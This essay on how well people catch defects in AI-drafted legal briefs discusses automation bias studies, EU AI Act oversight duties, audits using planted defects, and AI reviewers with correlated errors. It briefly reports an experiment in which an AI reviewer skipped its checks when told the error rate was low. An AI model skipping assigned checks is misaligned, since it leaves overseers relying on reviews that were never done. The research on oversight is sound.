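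Leff promised to confirm in future that he had the right draft before filing. That remedy relies on the same person remembering at the same busy moment. Software can do it more reliably with a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If anyone changes even a comma, the code changes. The office could use it like this:

1. The reviewer works on a numbered copy of the draft, and the software marks every correction.
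2. When the reviewer approves the brief, the system stores the hash of that exact file with the reviewer's name, the time and the checks completed.
3. The program that sends briefs computes the hash again and blocks any file that doesn't match an approval.
4. If someone edits the brief after approval, the system shows the reviewer the changes and asks for a new approval.

The program must be the only way to send a brief, because staff could otherwise bypass the hash check by attaching the file to an ordinary email.

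The office may rarely send the wrong version. If it sent the unreviewed version of 1% of its briefs, or 100 drafts, about 4 more defective briefs would reach clients each year. But the safeguard takes reviewers almost no time, and the office can verify that it works for every file.

Even careful checking of a draft's citations can't reveal a case that the draft leaves out, so it would not have saved Leff's petition. He gave the court the revised version that he said he had meant to file, and it still failed to mention the settled law against his argument. Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they had no jurisdiction over petitions of this kind. To find omitted cases, the reviewer has to do some research independently of the draft, starting from the legal question.

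### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override or ignore them, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

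These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Such systems include AI that helps a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Software that a private office uses to draft briefs for its own clients is probably not high-risk, but the same software could be if a court used it to prepare judgments.

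The duties for such listed uses were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for either group.

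Lawyers who sign court documents already have stricter duties. Nicholson and Moreno (2026), in *Florida's New AI Rule*, explain that Florida amended its rule on signing court papers, effective 15 June 2026, because of the risk of fabricated citations. In the JMOR case, the court based the duty to verify every citation on that rule. It added that failing to find the controlling law breached the separate duty of competence, even if Leff had not meant to mislead anyone. Florida's rules also forbid lawyers from knowingly concealing binding authority that goes against their client when the other side hasn't mentioned it.

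None of these duties has an exception for a defect rate below q†. A law firm must check the citations even if checking takes more time than it saves. It also cannot leave the checking to software. A decision quoted in The Habitat Group's report on a sanctioned leasing attorney says that lawyers may not delegate it to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". A program that finds each judgment and highlights the cited passage can still make the lawyer's reading much faster.

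Some courts also want a signed statement that someone has done the checking. Ontario requires lawyers to certify that every authority they cite is authentic, according to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has proposed a rule that would require human verification of AI-generated material from 1 January 2027. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate in 2024 but decided that existing duties were enough. Its notice telling lawyers to check their filings cited the wrong rule, apparently because someone had left out a digit, and the error was still on the court's website more than two years later.

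A reviewer's signed statement that a draft was checked is weak evidence that it was checked well. In *Evans v. Robertson*, a Michigan case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now (II)* (2026), the court had already sanctioned both parties for false citations when a magistrate judge ordered them to state in writing that they had personally checked each citation and that it supported their argument. Each then filed objections declaring that she had reviewed her citations and that they were accurate to the best of her knowledge. The plaintiff's objections cited a Michigan decision for the opposite of what it held, and many of the defendant's citations were also false.

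## Why reviewers miss errors

The Michigan case doesn't show why the false citations got through, because only the two parties know how carefully they looked. Experiments can reveal more about the causes, because the researchers plant the errors and know what a reviewer should find. The office's 83% catch rate came from a formula, and several of the rates researchers have measured are much lower.

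### Accepting takes less effort than correcting

One possible cause of automation bias is that a reviewer can accept a draft with one click, but rejecting it creates work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people from Prolific, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control which were wrong and how.

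They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in basic pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

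People who had to type corrections rejected fewer of the suggested figures, both wrong and right. Overall, 68% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work therefore made people more inclined to accept suggestions without making them less accurate overall. This is still a problem for the office, where missing a defect is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

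Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a clear difference, but attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a questionnaire a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, though they rejected fewer correct figures. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, some other trait may explain the difference.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on what kind it was. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They spent about the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so they didn't seem to slow down when a suggestion was wrong.

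The office's returned deposits are errors of this last kind, because the amount is in the file and only a rule excludes it. More time wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule. If reviewers caught 31% of the 300 deposit errors and 80% of the other 200 defective drafts, they would catch 253 in total, and 247 defective briefs would go out instead of 85.

The participants were crowdworkers, not trained staff. All of them saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses came from trusting an AI. The rules were difficult, and people who had to find the figures unaided might have made many of the same mistakes.

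### Doctors who reviewed drafted messages

Trained reviewers can also fail to correct errors. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately.

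If that range applies to each error separately, the doctors caught between 25% and 35% of the errors. At a catch rate of 30%, the office would release 350 defective briefs a year. The estimate is rough because the study was small. If 14 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such doctors who would miss it is 48% to 85%. Even if only 48% missed it, the catch rate would be 52%, far below 83%.

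Reviewers may miss errors partly because the drafts are well written. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare workers rated 20 replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but the raters found no significant difference in accuracy. A reviewer who checks a draft less carefully because it reads well is treating readability as a sign of accuracy, which these results don't support.

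Some evidence on experts is more encouraging. A 2025 survey found weaker automation bias among experts on realistic tasks, and military cadets showed less than half the general public's rate. These results are compatible with Biro's, because an expert may be less inclined to defer to a machine and still miss an error for other reasons, such as haste or a lack of information in the message. Biro's simulation measured only what the doctors sent. That is what matters to the patient, but it can't separate deference from these other causes. An office can't safely assume that experienced staff will accept everything, or that their experience protects its clients.

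### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have known for two decades that people overlook things they seldom encounter. Only 5% of drafts at the office are defective, compared with 22% of the drafts in the doctors' test and more than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions test.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, about four times the rate. In 1,000 pictures, they would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. The total is lower in the second case because there are fewer tools to miss.

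*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, not just laboratory volunteers, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. In one comparison, readers of mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

Suppose that a new model cuts the office's defect rate from 5% to 1%, and that reviewers spend as long on each brief as before. Because they now find so little, their catch rate falls from 83% to 70%. The 70% is only an assumption, but it shows how the effect works:

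| Defect rate | Catch rate | Released defects in 10,000 briefs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 85 |
| 1% | 83%, if nothing else changes | 17 |
| 1% | 70% | 30 |
| 1% | 15% | 85 |

The better model helps, but the office releases 30 defective briefs rather than the 17 a manager would predict from the old catch rate. The catch rate would have to fall to 15% to cancel the better model's benefit, as the last row shows. A reviewer who follows Lijo's formula knowingly checks less as drafts improve, but the reviewer in this example spends the full 8.9 minutes and believes the check is as good as ever.

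The frequency of each kind of error also matters. In a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

The office also has a mix of common and rare errors. Its 300 deposit errors affect 3% of briefs, so reviewers see one every few days and learn to look for them. Suppose the other 200 defects are of twenty kinds, each occurring ten times a year, or in 0.1% of briefs. If the game's rates applied, reviewers would catch 276 deposit errors and 54 of the others, a catch rate of 66%, and release 170 defective briefs. If the office then eliminated the deposit errors with software, released defects would fall to 146, but the catch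 rate would fall to 27%, even though the reviewers were working exactly as before. Software checks tend to remove the common, predictable errors and leave reviewers with the ones they are worst at finding.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses seem to be hasty responses, since people in one series of experiments caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An office can slow reviewers down if they miss rare defects because they answer too fast, but another five minutes at the end of a long afternoon may achieve little if their attention drifts.

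All of these experiments used pictures. The effect may be weaker for a reviewer who compares amounts with a case file, because the reviewer has a list of definite steps to follow. It could also be stronger when a fact is missing, because there is nothing on the page to notice.

### Twice the output for each reviewer

AI speeds up drafting, so the number of drafts can grow faster than the number of people who can review them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

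The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
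| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review and to have simply approved the rest. An approval without comments can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but careful readings are unlikely to have doubled while the number of reviews with comments stayed the same.

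The quality of the released code did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and that the growing number of pull requests could dilute the share of reversals. The company had also added automated review to most of its changes, which may have caught some defects that people no longer saw. An error in a settlement recommendation is less likely than an error in code to cause a failure that exposes it.

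Studies of public software projects suggest that the main problem may be a lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributions from people without ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of what one would expect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings, but also an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. People who do review AI output are therefore not always more lenient with it, though the extra rounds may only mean that the code needed more work.

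If the office doubled its output to 20,000 briefs without hiring more reviewers, each brief would get about four and a half minutes of review instead of 8.9. Lijo's formula gives a catch rate of 59% for that time, so about 410 of the 1,000 defective drafts would go out, nearly five times as many as before.

Skipping some briefs is no better. If reviewers kept to 8.9 minutes per brief but read only 68% of the current 10,000, the office's overall catch rate would be 0.68 × 0.83, or 56%, and 218 defective briefs would go out. If the office measured its catch rate only on the briefs that were reviewed, it would still get 83%.

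### When a reviewer makes a good draft worse

Besides missing errors, reviewers can introduce them into correct drafts. In the emissions experiment, the suggested figure for a BlackBerry table was correct, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% marked it as correct. The other 79% rejected it, and would have introduced an error if they had replaced it.

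The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

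Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI scored 73%. People who saw the AI's answers scored 69%, less than the AI alone, because they overruled it too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%, because the people knew the subject better than the AI and could tell when to trust it.

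Most of these experiments gave people an AI's advice on a narrow question rather than asking them to check a long draft against a file, and the AI systems predate current models. Still, the results fit the office's formula, in which the harm from spoiled drafts matters more as drafts improve. They also suggest that a manager should compare people and software separately for each part of a brief. A reviewer who corrects verified totals by hand will probably do harm, but one who knows how local courts treat similar claims can improve a recommendation even if the model is right more than half the time.

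### What the published failures can show

Many failures have also occurred outside the artificial conditions of experiments. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a university researcher found invented references in it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published reports with faulty footnotes. An audit in *The Lancet* found invented references in published research. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations now has over 2,000 entries.

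These cases show that defects get past organisations with strong reasons to prevent them. They are much weaker evidence of how well people review, because many involved no review. For example, in February 2026 a US federal appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 because she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and had not verified the output (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

A later case in the same court involved both. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes a July 2025 order in which Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It also attributed four phrases to the law that aren't in it, and cited declarations from four people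 who may not exist. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the draft had reached the court's public record without his chambers' usual review. If so, the order doesn't show how many errors that review would have caught.

The corrected order is more informative because everyone involved already knew that the text was unreliable. The state's lawyers had reported errors two days after the first order, and the court replaced it, but the new version still cited an appeal court decision that doesn't exist. Mississippi Today, a news organisation, publicly questioned the citation that month. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later order in which Wingate had again blocked the law, and sent the case to another judge.

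The appeal court also objected that Wingate's correction merely cut out the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them (quoted in the National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL*, 2026). A reviewer in the office could easily make the same mistake. Deleting an invented witness statement removes the false claim from the brief, but the severity grade may have depended on that statement.

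An Oklahoma judge had the same problem as Wingate. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), he told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases.

A count of failures can't give a catch rate, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose a public database lists 2,000 defective court documents. The reviewers' catch rate would be 71% if they had corrected another 5,000 documents before filing, and 98% if they had corrected another 98,000.

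Nobody can calculate a defect rate from Charlotin's database without knowing how many documents people wrote with AI. Two thousand failures would be 2% of 100,000 documents but 0.02% of ten million. A rise in the count could mean that reviewers are getting worse, that more people use AI, or that opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases. The count also includes only failures that somebody noticed. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist, whereas a poor recommendation may never attract attention. The office can therefore use Charlotin's database to learn what kinds of error to look for, but not to estimate how many of its own briefs are defective.

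### Review as a shield for a faulty system

If reviewers miss so many errors, requiring human review may do harm. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Many of these policies allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Green argues that research gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system that it could not have defended on its own merits. When the system fails, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output rather than the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

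The office could easily end up in this position. If a manager sets a target of 80 briefs a day, even a conscientious reviewer will miss 41% of the defective drafts, by Lijo's formula. If a client then complains about a wrong total, the log will show the reviewer's name, the time and a completed list of checks. The log protects clients from skipped reviews, but it can also make the reviewer look responsible for the effects of a workload the manager chose.

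Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to examine and reject that evidence.

Even at the doctors' catch rate of around 30%, the office's reviewers would correct 150 defective drafts a year, and the clients who receive those briefs would be better off. Poor review is therefore better than none, as long as the reviewers spoil few good drafts and the office would have used the system anyway. Green is concerned about the second condition. If the office would not have dared to issue unreviewed drafts, the fair comparison is with briefs that people write themselves. If those had a defect rate of 2%, the office would have released 200 defective briefs a year without AI and would now release 350.

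Others defend review because somebody has to answer for a decision. A named person can explain a recommendation to a client and change it, and may take more care if they could be blamed for mistakes. Courts take this view when they hold lawyers responsible for every citation. However, the evidence that incentives improve detection is weak. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect, although £0.75 is a much smaller incentive than a professional sanction. Responsibility is also compatible with most of what Green wants, since an office can hold reviewers accountable for careless work and managers accountable for the time, sources and authority they give reviewers.

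The EU's AI Act only partly addresses this problem. It sets no minimum catch rate, so an organisation can appoint a trained and competent reviewer without knowing how many errors that person finds. Green's proposal would require the office to produce that evidence before relying on review. The office's 83% figure would not qualify, because nobody has tested its reviewers on any drafts.

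## Testing the review and adding further checks

The office can measure its catch rate by giving reviewers drafts whose defects it already knows. It can also audit the briefs it has released, and add further checks if too many defects get through.

### Planting known defects

Suppose the office plants one realistic defect in each of 50 drafts and mixes them with the ordinary work. If reviewers find and correct 40 of the defects, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90% by the exact binomial method. At those rates, if 500 drafts a year were defective, the office would release between 50 and 170 defective briefs.

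This result applies to real defects only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. In the emissions experiment, people caught most swapped digits and similar mistakes but missed most errors that depended on the written rules. An office that planted only swapped digits could therefore measure a high catch rate while its reviewers missed most of the deposit errors.

It is easy to make planted errors too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Litvak made later errors harder to find partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

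The office can copy defects its auditors have found, in the same proportions, and include omissions such as the van driver's statement about the brakes. The set will still lack any kind of defect the auditors overlook.

Planted defects can also make reviewers more alert, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. If the office added all 50 test drafts to one week's 200 briefs, the share of defective drafts would rise from 5% to 24%. If it added five a week for ten weeks instead, the share would rise to only about 7%.

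No planted defect should ever reach a client. The office can prevent this as follows:

1. Someone who doesn't review briefs plants the defect in a copy of a draft.
2. The original goes to a different reviewer as usual.
3. The program that sends briefs keeps a hidden list of test copies and blocks them all, even if a reviewer approves one.
4. After the review, the system reveals the planted defect. If the reviewer also found a real defect, staff correct it in the original.

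The third step is necessary because a reviewer who misses the defect will approve the file, and the hash check will then let it through. Reviewing 50 test copies at 8.9 minutes each takes about seven and a half hours.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The office can also estimate how many real defects its reviewers miss, without planting any. Two reviewers read the same drafts separately, and the office compares the defects they list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many in a second catch are marked.

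Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 defects, the second finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 40, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of all the defects, the total is 36/0.75, or

40 × 36 / 30 = 48

Together they found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 different defects, so about two remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a defect is the same whether or not the other found it. But some defects are obvious and others are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 80 defects, 40 easy and 40 hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 40 in total, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of about 49 defects, with fewer than two missed by both reviewers, when both actually missed about 33. It also estimates that each reviewer catches 82% of the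 defects, when the true figure is 50%.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If neither knows that returned deposits don't count as payments, the deposit errors won't be on either list and the formula can't account for them. Comparing notes also lowers the estimate, because it increases the overlap between the lists. If one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on legal arguments, the overlap shrinks and the estimate may be too high.

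The method also takes a lot of reading. At a defect rate of 5%, both reviewers would have to read about 960 drafts to cover 48 defective ones.

### Auditing released briefs

An audit of released briefs measures the results clients experience. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

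The researchers had law students recheck 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least three students assessed each case separately, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority decided the result. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed amendments before judgment.

Of these cases, 92 came from a random sample of requests for judgment. Six of them had defects that should have prevented judgment, yet the court granted all 92. With only six such cases, the audit rules out a catch rate of 83% for these defects, but not one as high as 39%. Companies that buy debts filed these cases, so the audit doesn't measure how well people review AI drafts.

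The office could run a blind audit of 400 randomly chosen briefs after release, as it does for drafts, with the auditors starting from the case file. It could then compare each released brief with its stored draft. If 20 of the drafts had defects and 16 of those were sound by release, the catch rate for real defects is 80%. With only 20 defective drafts, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 92%. The comparison also shows how many sound drafts the reviewers spoiled.

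The office should decide in advance which results will lead to action, so that nobody can explain away a bad one afterwards. It might adopt these rules:

| Result | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 36 or fewer of 50 planted defects | The catch rate is probably below 83% | Allow more time per brief or add another check |
| 8 or more of 400 released briefs are defective | The released defect rate is probably above 1% | Fully review every brief of the affected types |
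| 14 or more of 400 are defective | The rate is probably above 2%, the figure assumed earlier for briefs people write themselves | Stop issuing AI-drafted briefs until a new test succeeds |
| One brief has a defect that software should have made impossible | A supposed guarantee has failed | Stop that type of brief until an engineer finds the cause |

The numbers in the first three rows are the points at which a 95% confidence interval excludes the rate in question. An office whose mistakes do more harm should set stricter limits. Finding no defects in an audit of 400 briefs wouldn't justify ending the review, since it shows only that reviewed briefs have a defect rate below about 0.75%.

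### What a second reviewer adds

If the tests show that too many defects get through, the office could have a second person read every brief. The first reviewer catches 83% of defective drafts and misses 85 a year. If the second reviewer also catches 83% of those, 0.17 × 85, or about 14, go out each year. This assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a defect because the first missed it.

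A second reviewer usually catches a smaller share of defects than the first, because the defects that get past the first reviewer are harder than average to spot. If the second reviewer catches only half of them, about 42 defective briefs go out.

The second reading takes another 1,480 hours a year, or about 21 hours for each defect removed if misses are independent and 35 hours if the second reviewer catches half. In Lijo's example, a missed defect takes up only ten hours, so the office should reserve second readings for briefs in which a mistake would do much more harm.

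The second reviewer will add more if they work differently from the first. Someone who writes down the important facts from the case file before opening the draft may notice an omission that someone who starts with the draft would miss. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's notes or know that the brief has already passed, since either could encourage a quicker reading.

### Using AI reviewers

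A second language model can read every draft at little cost. However, the experiment in *Counting the Bandages* showed that an AI reviewer may skip its checks if its instructions give a low error rate. It also isn't clear how many defects a model would find that people miss.

Litvak's study gives some idea of what AI reviewers can catch. He planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers, including statistical mistakes, unjustified claims about causes and missing information. General-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

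All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. The systems were given only the altered papers, whereas a reviewer at the office can compare a draft with the case file. A model may miss omissions even with the case file, because Litvak cites earlier research in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages when they had both versions of the document.

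The systems' misses also overlapped heavily. All eleven systems in Litvak's results missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing even one of the same errors would have been under 2%. Some of the eleven were the same model with different settings, which accounts for part of the overlap.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. Another model decided which comments matched, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

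Whether an AI reviewer is worthwhile for the office could depend on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose it finds half of the 85 defects that people miss but also raises two false alarms per brief, each of which takes two minutes to dismiss. Staff would spend 667 hours a year dismissing them, or about 16 hours for each defect removed. At one false alarm for every two briefs, they would spend about four hours per defect removed.

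### How far the errors of different models coincide

An AI reviewer can't correct a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random.

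Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade the others, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Buying the reviewer from a different vendor is therefore not enough. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better sign of independence. They used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common. On ten other tests, pairs of models with less in common shared fewer errors, but even the least similar fifth of pairs shared more than chance would predict. The relationship was modest, so the office would learn more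 by testing an AI reviewer on defects from the office's own drafts.

Different models can also make similar forecasting errors, which matters for recommendations that depend on how a claim is likely to end. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

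Shared errors are a particular problem if the office lets several models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement came from the questions, a few of which depended on documents the models didn't have. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

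Litvak's systems did better together because Litvak counted an error as caught if any one of them found it. The office should use AI reviewers in the same way, by showing a person every point that any of them raises. The person can then check a lone objection against the case file, whereas a vote wouldn't show whether it is correct. Showing every point keeps the useful objections, but also every system's false alarms.

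### An assistant that cites its evidence

False alarms take less time to dismiss if the reviewer can see the evidence immediately. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for default judgments that shows this evidence. It searches the case file for relevant passages and confirms that each quotation appears there before writing a recommendation. The reviewer sees the recommendation beside the quotation and can open the page the quotation came from.

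The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. The improvement was largest where they had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt.

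Much of the gain came from rejecting fewer sound cases. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it. The published rates imply that students caught about 75% of defects without the assistant and 84% with it, but most of that increase came from a single requirement and few defective cases.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that others got right without help. Experienced court staff might benefit more or less than students. The results are still encouraging for the office, since its reviewers also search files for dates and amounts.

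### Highlighting doubtful passages and omissions

Software can also direct a reviewer's attention to parts of a draft. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consultancy Accenture, in which staff used ChatGPT's text to write company summaries. One group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and a list of omitted information in blue. A second group also saw text that was probably correct highlighted in purple, and a third saw no highlights.

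People without highlights noticed 17% of the omissions. Those who saw highlights only on possible errors and omissions noticed 54% and did not take significantly longer. The group that also saw probably correct text marked in purple noticed 48%, but took 43% longer on one task and 61% longer on the other. The purple marking therefore added time without any apparent benefit.

People had helped to prepare these highlights, so fully automatic ones might be less accurate. The choice of what to highlight matters too. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI-written code. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability had no benefit, but highlighting those that a programmer would probably need to edit helped participants work faster and make more precise edits. Participants pointed out that a highlight can't show what is missing.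 The Accenture tool listed omissions separately, and the office could similarly list the facts in a case file that the draft doesn't mention.

The office shouldn't rely on reviewers' opinions of such aids. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that participants with highlights were no more likely to say that the highlights had made them more accurate. Comparing how well reviewers catch planted defects with and without highlights would be better evidence.

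### Giving an opinion before seeing the draft

A reviewer who sees the model's severity grade first may find it hard to judge the case independently. The system could hide the grade until the reviewer has read the file and recorded their own. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order with trainee teachers, who had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong.

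When the advice was wrong, 53.5% of answers were correct if participants had answered before seeing it, and 37.3% if they had seen it first. They copied the wrong advice completely in 25.8% of cases when they had answered first and in 46.8% when they had seen the advice first. When the advice was right, 65.2% of answers were correct if participants had answered first and 66.2% if they had seen the advice first, a difference that could easily be chance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also reports that people judged criminal cases more accurately if they gave their verdict before seeing wrong AI advice.

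Answering before seeing the AI's advice can make people resist good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants reading medical images were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, if they recorded a provisional answer first, though they took no longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%. That difference wasn't significant, but the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so resisting its advice was often a mistake.

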